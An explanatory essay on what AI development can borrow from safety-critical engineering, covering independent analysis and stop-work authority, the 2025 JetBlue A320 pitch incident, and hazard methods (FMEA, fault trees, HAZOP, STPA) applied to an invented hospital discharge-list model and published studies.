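# Independent risk analysis and engineers' power to stop work: what AI development can take from safety-critical engineering

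## What do safety-critical engineers do that AI developers might copy?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Examples include aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems, train brakes and hospital ventilators. The industries that build them have spent decades learning to predict how a design might hurt someone. In commercial aviation the results are very good. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), put the fatality risk on jet airliners in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

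In safety-critical industries, people other than the designers search for ways a system can cause harm, and some engineers and officials can halt work or refuse a design. AI developers have begun to talk about borrowing from safety-critical engineering. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs. It named aviation and nuclear power as the standard of rigour and conceded that AI would have trouble meeting it.

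Safety engineers give a few ordinary words narrow meanings. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad enough conditions. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A failure mode is a particular way a part can fail, such as a valve sticking open or a valve sticking shut. No system is perfectly safe, so the National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. That level differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military service. Safety is also distinct from reliability. Course notes from Central Connecticut State University point out that a system can meet its specification exactly and still cause an accident because the specification was wrong.

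### The life of a flight-control computer

Airbus A320-family airliners have a computer called the ELAC (elevator aileron computer), which controls the tail and wing surfaces that pitch the nose up and down and roll the aircraft.

Work on such a computer begins with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for hazards, their causes and the measures that would prevent them. One obvious hazard is an elevator that moves without a command. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), an order from the European Union's aviation regulator, states that in the worst case this movement could load an A320 beyond what its structure can bear. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, classifies a failure as catastrophic if it kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

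The severity of a failure then determines how rare it has to be. The FAA's guideline is roughly one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure condition, one in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. A fleet of 6,000 airliners, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 45 years to log a billion hours. No manufacturer can demonstrate the one-in-a-billion rate by flying, so engineers have to argue from the design that the aircraft meets it.

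The analysis produces safety requirements, which state what the design must do, or must never do, to stay within those limits. Under one FAA principle, designers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however low the calculated probability, and must ensure that the result is not catastrophic. Failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. Three copies of a part therefore do not count as backups for one another if the same cold snap would break all three, which is an example of what engineers call a common-cause failure.

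Engineers design the system to meet its requirements. One hazard they design for is cosmic radiation, because a single energetic particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, turning a 0 into a 1. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that the main defence is redundancy. Three channels perform the same calculation and a voter takes the majority answer, so the result from the two unaffected channels prevails over the one that the particle hit. Daniels also worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, where the regulator wanted protection in the software as well. The team identified the data whose corruption would matter and stored each item three times, so that the program could spot a damaged copy and restore it from the other two.

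Verification checks the finished computer against its requirements through tests, reviews and analysis. Testing alone is not enough, because tests may never trigger a rare accident, and no finite number of them can prove that an elevator will never move without a command. Engineers therefore also show how they worked. The FAA uses the term "development assurance" for the planned, systematic steps that give adequate confidence that the team has found and corrected its errors in requirements, design and implementation.

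Developers do much of the risk analysis themselves because it requires close knowledge of the design, and independent reviewers then examine it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that the degree of independence generally rises with the potential for harm. In many sectors the developer also assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator considers the safety case before approving the product. Meeting the numerical safety targets does not guarantee approval, and the FAA treats it as evidence that may not be sufficient.

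### When the analysis misses something

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the autopilot corrected the pitch after four or five seconds, and that the drop probably happened as control switched between the elevator aileron computers (ELACs). The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records.

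The board, which answers to neither the airline nor the manufacturer, led the investigation. JetBlue and the pilots' union joined as parties, and Airbus and Thales, which makes the ELACs, served as technical advisers. The ELACs were examined at a Thales site in France with the board's investigators present.

Airbus's own assessment pointed to the computer's software. According to Daniels, the company found that a recent release, L104, was vulnerable to bit flips. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, and EASA made the instruction binding the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, though they could make a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA issued a matching order, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). About 6,000 jets were potentially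 affected, Fortune reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). By 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the fix, according to *Single event upset*, a page by the Belgian solar research centre SIDC.

The episode is better evidence for the power to halt than for the analysis that came before it. If Airbus is right about the software, an update to a mature design passed through development and approval with a dangerous flaw in it. The fleet flew for 29 days between the incident and the order. The cause is also still uncertain. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, but calls this a guess. In July 2026 EASA still described the computer's malfunction as a possible contributing factor. It was also unclear to outsiders who owned the software. In the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*,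 safety engineers passed on a statement by Thales to Reuters that it was not responsible for the software that ran the function in question.

### Independent analysis and the power to halt

An analyst is independent to the extent that they do not share the designers' chain of command, budget, incentives or assumptions. Independence ranges from that of a colleague on another team to that of a government agency.

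The power to halt or change a design also takes several forms. A regulator can ground aircraft, as EASA did with the affected A320s. Inside a company or agency, a technical authority, which is an engineer or office outside the project, owns the technical requirements and alone can grant exceptions to them. Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a task that looks unsafe, without prior approval. All of these work best where the system has a safe state, a condition it can be left in without causing harm. A train reaches a safe state by stopping, but an airliner at cruising height has to land first.

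Independent risk analysis and the power to stop work are both needed because the people who build a system work to a deadline and have trouble seeing the flaws in their own assumptions. The National Academies note that an error found late costs far more to fix than one found while the team is still writing requirements, so the pressure to explain a hazard away is greatest near the end, when there is the least time to deal with it. An engineer who assumed that a memory cell keeps its value will probably also write tests that rely on that assumption. A separate analyst can help catch such mistakes, but a manager facing a deadline can read the analyst's warning and ship the product anyway, so someone also needs the power to stop it.

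### How a company makes and releases a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers create one by training a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. An algorithm changes the parameters little by little to reduce the network's errors. A language model's errors are at first wrong predictions of the next word in a very large body of text. A second phase shapes the model for particular tasks, often through reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm strengthens behaviour that is rewarded. The computation that adjusts the parameters is called a training run.

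Evaluations test what the model can do and how it behaves. METR, an AI evaluation group, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists tests during training as well as before and after deployment. After training, company staff begin to use the model, and the company may later release it to customers. OpenAI uses much the same stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, which covers research, internal deployment and external deployment.

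An analyst could first get involved before the training run begins, while the model is still a plan. The analyst would ask what the new model might be able to do and whether the computers that train it are properly sealed off. A halt is least disruptive at this stage, but the company can also interrupt a run that is under way. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned run remained on hold.

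The step from research to internal use is another possible checkpoint. It matters more now because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. The British government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Release comes next and is the nearest equivalent to certifying an aircraft. An outside analyst can contribute at this stage too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists consultation with internal and external experts among the inputs to its risk assessments. After release, a company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

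### A component in a product, or a model for any purpose

Much of the existing work on AI in safety engineering concerns systems narrower than a frontier model, such as a neural network that spots pedestrians for a car or reads X-rays in a medical device. The AI is a component with a stated job, and engineers can assess it as part of the whole product. The rest of the product can also make up for its weaknesses. For example, radar can back up a camera, and a car can slow down and leave more room when its sensors cannot identify what is ahead.

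McDermid and colleagues use "downstream" safety to mean safety judged in the place of use. Their example is a humanoid robot, which needs one analysis for a care home and another for a factory. In the care home, engineers would limit how hard it can touch frail people. In the factory, the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

A general-purpose model reaches the market without a fixed context of use, so its developers tend to assess capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human control. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, and note that such capabilities are neither hazards nor failure modes in the traditional sense. One of them advised on an electric motor that carmakers might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle or in other arrangements, and covering all the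 possibilities proved harder than analysing one actual vehicle. A language model has many more possible uses. Both upstream and traditional safety analysis apply when a company builds a general-purpose model into a particular product, for instance to plan voyages for an uncrewed ship.

### Complexity, opacity and testability

AI systems differ from most of what safety engineers are used to in three respects, and all three are sharpest in general-purpose models.

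In a complex system, behaviour arises from interactions, so an engineer cannot predict what the whole will do just from knowing each part. The FAA calls a system complex when people struggle to understand its operation or failures without analytical methods. In 1998, an aviation advisory group warned that techniques suited to simple systems might not cover highly integrated ones, and the response included development assurance. A frontier model has billions of interacting parameters, and it also interacts with users and other software. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon match those for aircraft, citing the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability.

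Neural networks are more opaque than conventional software. Programmers wrote the A380's landing-gear software, so Daniels's team could go through it and pick out the data that needed protection. A neural network follows rules that nobody wrote and nobody can fully read. Researchers are working on ways to extract explanations from the parameters, but according to the National Academies, an inspector cannot yet look inside a large network for gaps or errors in what it has learned.

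AI systems are hard to test because tests cover only a small fraction of possible uses. A learned model is untrustworthy on inputs unlike its training data, and engineers struggle to say which inputs those are, since in raw pixels almost every photograph is far from every other. A chatbot that takes questions on nearly any subject has no clear limit on what needs testing. The National Academies compared a 5 percent error rate, which counts as excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems can achieve. The two differ by a factor of at least 50 million, though the comparison is loose because a mislabelled photograph is not an accident and the rest of a product can catch many mistakes.

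## How does a hazard analysis work, and what does one look like for an AI system?

A hazard analysis is mostly a series of meetings. People who know different sides of a system go through a description of it piece by piece, ask what could go wrong, and write down the answers and how they plan to respond. The main methods differ in where the team starts. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the parts to the harm, while fault tree analysis works back from the harm. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team examines what passes between the parts. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team examines who controls what, which can reveal dangers even when every part works.

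One invented example, with invented numbers, illustrates all four. A 74-year-old woman is going home after a week in hospital with pneumonia. She has taken a blood thinner for years because her irregular heartbeat could cause a clot and then a stroke. Ward staff paused the drug before a procedure on her lungs. The hospital's record shows it as "stopped", although everyone meant her to restart it. A language model reads the record and drafts the list of medicines she should take at home. A doctor reads the draft on a screen, edits it if necessary and signs it. The hospital pharmacist then packs the medicines and hands them over with a copy of the list.

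### FMEA: from the parts to the harm

An FMEA needs a description of the process, usually a flowchart, and a team from several professions. The team lists the ways each step can fail (its "failure modes"), with their causes and effects. It then gives every failure mode three scores, normally from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and difficulty of detection (how easily existing checks miss it). Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number". The output is a table like this one, which the team sorts by priority before deciding what to fix.

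| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft garbles the end date of the antibiotic | Model misreads a date format | A few days' tablets too many or too few | 4 | 8 | 6 | 192 |
| Draft omits the blood thinner | Record shows a paused drug as stopped | Possible stroke | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |

Based on these numbers, the team would fix the dates first. Occurrence is the least reliable score, because nobody has long experience of how often a newly installed model leaves out a drug. Suppose the team knows only that the occurrence score for the omitted blood thinner is between 2 and 6. Its priority could then range from 126 to 378, while the garbled date has a priority of 192. The blood thinner comes second if its occurrence score is 3, but first, with a priority of 252, if the score is 4. The team therefore does not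 know enough to justify the order in the table.

The arithmetic would be invalid even with better data, because the scores are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not distance. Severity 8 is worse than severity 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, a column for Quality Digest, that addition requires a scale with equal steps, and that multiplication also requires a true zero, which even Celsius temperatures lack. The hospital could just as well have given a disabling stroke a severity score of 10 instead of 9. The order of the harms would stay the same, but the omitted blood thinner would now score 210 and rank above the garbled date.

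Occurrence scales are often closer to logarithmic, with each step up meaning an event is several times as frequent. If all three scales worked that way, with the same multiple at every step, the team should add the scores instead of multiplying them, and the blood thinner would score higher, at 19 to 18. Very different dangers can also have the same product. Of the 24 ways to reach a score of 60, one is 10 × 2 × 3, a rare failure that kills, and another is 2 × 10 × 3, a trivial failure that happens all the time.

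Real hospital scores vary widely. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* reports priorities of 163 in one hospital and 480 in another for the same failure, a nurse's inadequate hand washing before clearing a patient's airway. Hand washing may have been worse in the second hospital. But 163 is a prime number, so it cannot be the product of three whole-number scores from 1 to 10. The team presumably averaged its members' scores, and ordinal scales do not support averaging either. The threshold for "high risk" also varies. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospital care, lists thresholds of 65, 150 and 212.5, though the studies did not all use the same scales.

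*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested the method by comparing its results with direct observation of the work, the opinions of other staff and the hospital trust's incident reports. Two teams in a British hospital setting each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams' maps of the process matched what observers saw, but both teams missed failures that their colleagues could name, including the kind that staff reported most often. These results are a good reason to keep FMEA's process mapping but distrust its ranking of failures.

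Some industries no longer multiply the three ratings. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's guide, engineers following the handbook of the American and German car industry associations now look up the three ratings together in a table, so that low scores on the other two cannot offset a high severity. The invented hospital could do something similar by dealing with every failure of severity 9 or 10 before looking at the other columns.

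Even with better ranking, a team doing an FMEA analyzes one failure at a time. The team would list the omitted drug on one row and the doctor who signs without checking on another, but the method doesn't require them to consider the two together.

### Fault trees: from the harm to its causes

A fault tree shows how events could combine to cause one event that the analyst wants to rule out, called the top event. The analyst starts from the top event and works backwards to everything that could cause it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an update of the *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) that Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues wrote for the American nuclear regulator, the tree should show the events that are necessary and sufficient for the top event. The analyst therefore needs to know how the system works as well as what it is made of.

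Logical gates join the events. Under an AND gate, all the events below must happen to cause the one above. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For the patient in the example, the tree might look like this:

- **Top event: the patient goes home without her blood thinner.** AND gate, so both of these must happen:
  - The signed list omits the drug. OR gate, so either of these is enough:
    - The doctor signs a draft that omits it. AND gate:
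      - The draft omits the drug. OR gate: the record shows it as stopped, or the model leaves out a drug that the record shows as current.
      - The doctor does not notice. OR gate: the doctor does not compare the draft with the record, or the record shows the drug as stopped.
    - The doctor deletes the drug from a correct draft by mistake.
  - The pharmacist does not notice. OR gate: the pharmacist does not compare the list with the record, or the record shows the drug as stopped.

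In the tree, two people have to miss the omission, but the same event, a record that shows the drug as stopped, appears in three places. If the record is wrong, the draft omits the drug, and neither the doctor's comparison nor the pharmacist's shows a discrepancy. One wrong entry is enough to send the patient home without her drug, even if the model works properly and both people do their checks. The FAA's rules on independence are meant to catch this kind of common-cause failure.

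Analysts find such shortcuts by reducing the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. This tree has three:

1. The record shows the drug as stopped.
2. The doctor deletes the drug by mistake, and the pharmacist does not check.
3. The model leaves out a drug that the record shows as current, the doctor does not check, and the pharmacist does not check.

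Only the last involves a mistake by the model, and it also requires two human lapses. A hospital that spent its whole safety budget on a more accurate model would do nothing to prevent the first two. The course notes from Central Connecticut State University recommend reducing the number of single causes as far as possible. The pharmacist could ask the patient what she was taking before she came in, which gives a second source that does not depend on the record. The wrong entry would then do harm only if another lapse also occurred.

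A fault tree covers only the top event at its head. If the draft listed the blood thinner twice, under its brand name and its chemical name, the patient could bleed dangerously, and the analyst would need another tree to find out how. The tree also goes no deeper than the analyst's knowledge. Under "the elevator moves without a command", an aircraft engineer can continue down to valves, wiring and power supplies. Under "the model leaves out a drug that the record shows as current", there are no known parts to continue to, and the branch stops. (Engineers often go on to put a probability on each basic event, which for an AI model is a separate and harder problem.)

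### HAZOP: deviations in what flows

Chemical engineers devised the HAZOP for plants where much of the danger comes from what runs through the pipes. The team divides a detailed drawing of the plant into sections and writes down the design intent for each, such as carrying a particular liquid at a set flow rate and temperature. It then applies a fixed set of guide words to that intent. "More" applied to temperature gives "too hot", and "reverse" applied to flow gives "liquid runs backwards". For each realistic deviation, the team records the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any further action.

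Information can take the place of the liquid. In the hospital, the design intent for one section might be that the model gives the doctor, before the patient leaves, a complete and correct list of the medicines she should take at home. The guide words then yield deviations such as these:

| Guide word | Deviation in the draft list |
|---|---|
| No | No draft appears, and the doctor writes the list from memory |
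| More | A dose is too high |
| Less | A dose is too low |
| As well as | The list is right but also includes a sedative meant only for the ward |
| Part of | The blood thinner is missing |
| Reverse | The list tells the patient to stop a drug that she should continue |
| Other than | The list belongs to another patient |
| Early | The model drafts the list before a kidney test that should change a dose |
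| Late | The draft arrives after the patient has gone home |

Few teams would think of all nine unprompted. The guide words are useful for a new technology because they do not depend on a list of past failures. A team can ask what would happen if the draft belonged to the wrong patient without knowing whether the model has ever made that mistake.

A HAZOP looks for deviations from the design intent, so it can miss flaws in the intent itself. Suppose the specification requires the model to list every drug that the record shows as current. The record shows the blood thinner as stopped, so a draft without it matches the intent, and the guide word "part of" produces no deviation. A good team might still notice the problem, but the method gives it no particular reason to question the specification. A HAZOP also needs a fairly finished design, and it can miss dangers that arise only when several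 flows interact.

### STPA: who controls what

NASA's handbook describes fault trees, and the methods that step forward from a cause to its effects, as "failure-based", but some accidents happen without a failure. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that unfolds its legs as it comes in to land. The vibration registers as a touchdown, so the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air, as it should after a real landing. *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses prescription software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In one scenario, a clinician places a single order for two drugs that patients should never combine. No warning appears, because the software compares each new drug with those the patient already takes but does not compare the two new ones with each other.

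STPA treats safety as a control problem. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and explain how each could occur. An analyst can begin with a rough sketch, before anyone has designed the details. The output is a set of requirements, each traceable to the loss it should prevent.

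A loss is anything the system's stakeholders refuse to accept. For the discharge list, the obvious loss is the patient's death or injury, but the method allows others, and the Veterans Affairs analysis included clinician burnout. The analyst then states each hazard for the system as a whole, for instance "the patient leaves hospital with a list that does not match the medicines she needs". Writing "the model omits a drug" at this stage would be a mistake, because it names a cause, and an analyst who starts from one cause is likely to overlook the others. Inverting the hazard gives the first safety constraint, that the patient must leave with a list that matches the medicines she needs.

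The control structure is a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Authority runs downwards from the hospital managers, who set the rules for using the model, to the doctor, the pharmacist and then the patient. The doctor's signature goes down the diagram as a command, and the model's draft goes up to the doctor as information. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can be enough to make a flaw obvious. In this case, the doctor has the authority to approve the list but gets no information about what the model left out.

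### Four ways an approval can be unsafe

A control action is a command or decision by which one part of the structure directs another. For each one, the analyst asks about four cases. "Doctor approves the list" gives the following:

- **Not given.** The doctor does not approve a list when the patient is ready to leave, and she goes home without instructions for her new antibiotic.
- **Given wrongly.** The doctor approves the list while it omits a blood thinner that she still needs.
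- **Too early or too late.** The doctor approves the list before the result of a kidney test that should change a dose, or only after the pharmacist has packed the medicines from an older version.
- **Stopped too soon or kept up too long.** The doctor approves the list on Friday, the patient's discharge slips to Sunday, and the approval stays in force although her treatment changed on Saturday.

The last case applies only to actions that have a duration, such as holding down a brake. If a signature is a single act, the analyst marks the case as not applicable. If the hospital's software treats approval as valid until somebody withdraws it, approval has a duration and can stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. The team therefore has to find out which kind of approval it has.

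Each entry has to give the actual context that makes the action unsafe. "The doctor approves the list believing it to be complete" would be a poor entry because the doctor's belief is a possible reason for the action, and reasons come in the next step. Leveson and Thomas call the four cases provably complete. They do cover the ways a command can be wrong, but people still have to identify the contexts. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, their report on the Veterans Affairs software, that their list of unsafe actions is not exhaustive.

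The team would repeat the exercise for other actions, such as the pharmacist's release of the medicines or a manager's decision to install a new version of the model. Automation can lengthen the list of unsafe control actions. MIT's catalogue of STPA research describes a 2016 analysis by Thomas and France of four designs for automated parking. More automation reduced the impact of some driver errors but introduced new ones, and the highly automated designs had 50 percent more unsafe control actions to prevent.

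### Two loss scenarios and what they require

In the last step, analysts work out why an unsafe action might happen and how a correct action might fail to take effect. One scenario of each type follows.

In the first, the doctor approves a list without the blood thinner. The record shows the paused drug as stopped, so the model leaves it out. The review screen shows only the draft, which is tidy and plausible. The doctor has seven other patients to send home and sees nothing on the page to question. Three requirements follow:

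1. The record must distinguish "paused" from "stopped", and must name the person who will decide when a paused drug restarts.
2. The review screen must show every drug that the patient took before admission and that the draft omits.
3. The doctor must mark each of those drugs as "restart" or "stop" before the software accepts a signature.

For the second requirement, ordinary code should compare the two lists, because the language model could repeat its mistake if it summarized its own omissions.

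There is good reason to doubt that a pop-up warning would work, though it would be easier to add. The Veterans Affairs software produced 10 million alerts in 30 days, and clinicians overrode 85 percent of them by one count and 92 percent by another. Those percentages are somewhat inflated, because clicking "OK" on a message that asked for no action counts as an override. Still, a doctor who dismisses most warnings will probably dismiss this one too. Doctors can also start clicking through compulsory decisions without much thought if there are too many, so the hospital would need to keep the list of omitted drugs short and check how quickly doctors click through it.

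In the second scenario, the doctor notices the omission, adds the blood thinner and signs. A late test result then reaches the record, the software generates a new draft with the model, and this draft replaces the signed version in the pharmacist's queue. The pharmacist packs the medicines from a list that no doctor has seen. To prevent this, the software must lock the text when the doctor signs, any later change must cancel the approval and alert the doctor, and the pharmacist's system must reject any list without a valid approval.

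An FMEA might have found the first scenario, since its table had a row for "the draft omits the blood thinner". It would be less likely to find the second, in which the model, the doctor and the pharmacist each do what they are supposed to do.

### How much more does STPA find?

The best direct evidence is a 2022 blind comparison by Jamal, Arif, Arooj and Thomas. Separate expert teams applied HAZOP and STPA to a real system whose flaws had already caused a costly incident, and neither team knew about the flaws. The STPA team identified dangerous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP team missed, and its recommendations would have prevented the incident. But the study covered only one system, so the teams' skill could explain part of the difference, and Thomas helped develop STPA. In a 2021 study, also with Thomas, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff learned STPA and found real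 design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The staff judged STPA a suitable complement to the regulator's existing work.

STPA also has limitations. The basic method considers the worst case and does not estimate likelihood, so a team can end up with hundreds of unranked scenarios. A 2023 guide by VTT, the Finnish research centre, treats ranking as an optional extension. The control diagram does not normally show physical closeness either, so it is poorly suited to working out how a fire might spread between cabinets. Writing scenarios is also hard for beginners. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

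### What the analyst needs to know about the model

Much of the hospital analysis required no knowledge of how the language model works. The table separates the steps that depend on the surrounding system from those that depend on the model.

| Method | Needs only the system around the model | Needs the model's inside, or tests in its place |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Effects, severity, chance that a check catches the error | Causes within the model, occurrence |
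| Fault tree | Branches for the record, the doctor and the pharmacist | Everything below "the model leaves out a drug that the record shows as current" |
| HAZOP | Deviations in the draft, their consequences, safeguards | Why the model would produce each deviation |
| STPA | Losses, hazards, control structure, unsafe approvals | Scenarios that explain why the model wrote what it did |

Hazard analysis already deals with components whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Leveson and Thomas point out that control structures often include people, for whom no executable model exists, and they analyse a pilot's actions in the same way as a computer's. The doctor in the example is also such a component. But hospitals have long experience of how doctors make mistakes, and they know that tiredness and interruptions make those mistakes more likely. They have much less experience with language models,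 and some of what they learn may stop being true when the supplier installs a new version. After an update, the team could keep most of the middle column but would have to reconsider the right-hand one.

Tests can fill part of that column. The hospital could run the model on several thousand past discharges, compare its drafts with the lists pharmacists carefully checked at the time, and count the missing blood thinners. The FMEA would then have a measured rate instead of a guess, at least for patients and records similar to those in the sample. The team still would not know why the model leaves the drugs out, so it could not tell for which unusual patients this might happen more often.

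The requirements from the first loss scenario avoid this difficulty, because the screen would show that a drug was missing, whatever the reason. They work because the draft can be checked against the list of what the patient took before admission. Suppose instead that the hospital asked the model to summarise ten years of notes that the doctor has no time to read. The control diagram would look the same and the doctor would still sign, but would catch few errors. A second language model could check the summary, which would add an AND gate to the fault tree. To work out how much protection that gate gives, the analyst would need to know whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes, which depends on how their developers trained them.

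## What happened when hazard analysis was tried on AI systems?

In the hospital example, the language model was one component of the system, and most of the useful findings concerned the components around it. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI safety work should generally examine the whole system in this way. Technical choices about a model cannot alone make an AI system safe, because the harm also depends on who uses the output, whom it affects and which institutions govern its use.

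One of Dobbe's examples is software that predicts crime. Its developers can adjust the model until it passes a statistical test of fairness, but adjusting the model does not change where the police patrol. If officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, they will go on making more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version.

Dobbe also applies control theory's four conditions for controlling a process. The controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it behaves. A risk-classification system played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. By Dobbe's account, officials acted on illegitimate inputs, nothing in the system represented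 how an accusation would affect a family, and families who were wrongly flagged had no safeguards.

These diagnoses were all made after the event. Dobbe believes that analysts would "naturally" have identified the Dutch hazards if they had included the families in their picture of the system. This is plausible, but nobody tested it. Another example only partly supports Dobbe's argument. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised a design that let drivers stop paying attention, which fits the argument. But it also found that the car's automation could not identify a truck crossing its path, which is a shortcoming of the technical component itself. Developers therefore still have to work on the model, even though the argument shows that this work is not enough.

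### What practitioners made of FMEA and STPA

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who might have to use the two methods, FMEA and STPA, for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. The participants came from six companies and all worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for ten minutes.

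The interviewees liked the structure of FMEA and STPA. Their own practice was mostly brainstorming, literature searches and tests designed from scratch for each project, and some of the companies' ethics reviews were optional. However, FMEA requires a score for how often a failure happens, and one research scientist said that with many social harms "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". STPA requires a diagram of the whole system, and another scientist had found it very hard to get machine-learning teams to produce one. Several people wondered how either method could work on a model with no defined application, such as a large language model.

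They also doubted that their employers would support it. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and one product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do this work. Some were interested in STPA only if they first saw concrete evidence that it worked.

None of the 30 had expertise in safety engineering, so most of what they knew about STPA probably came from the five-minute explanation. Their answers are good evidence of the obstacles inside their own companies, but not of the method's merits. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, with eight interviewees, was less encouraging. According to Rismani and colleagues' summary, it found that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems, partly because of weak incentives and the fast pace of the industry.

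### What the analysts found

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then applied both methods to a real type of product: text-to-image models, which generate pictures from a written description. They analysed three stages: filtering the training data, building the model into a product with input and output filters, and a film-maker's use of the product to sketch scenes for a client. They drew on workshops with 15 artists, interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such models, and published documents. The lead author carried out all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each.

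| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Building the product | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Many entries were already familiar, such as filters that let sexual images through. Others were new, as far as the researchers could tell. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove recently coined English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The finished model would then be unable to draw what artists from those groups described. The analysts found this hazard with both methods.

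The lists are the same length but contain different items. STPA also led the analysts to communication failures between teams. The staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late to be used. The product team might never see the results from the filters on the finished images, and so set the wrong limits on the model. Testing the model would not reveal either problem, and companies rarely publish such things about themselves.

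It is much less clear whether any of these failures would have happened. The researchers checked their lists against the literature, which can show that a failure is new to researchers but not that it is real. They say full validation is hard because the failures have not yet occurred. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. A specialist team with access to a company's internal documents might have produced quite different lists.

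In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) then asked whether AI calls for a different method because of its opacity, uncertainty about what a system can do, and the great variety of its possible outputs. They applied STPA to three systems that differ widely in these respects. The simplest used linear regression, a basic statistical formula, and was being designed by Dutch researchers to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies before the doctors suspected it. The second was a Canadian project in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm would set insulin doses for people with diabetes, with no human approving each dose. The third was again a text-to-image model.

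The analysis of the sepsis case identified an unsafe action that is easy to overlook. The team preparing the data might include a variable that already reflects a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, such as a record that a blood test was ordered. The formula would then look accurate in development because it was detecting the doctors' suspicion, but it would give no early warning in use. To draw the control diagram, the analysts also had to decide what the alert was for. It is information passed up to doctors if they may ignore it, but a command, placed above them in the diagram, if the hospital requires them to act on it.

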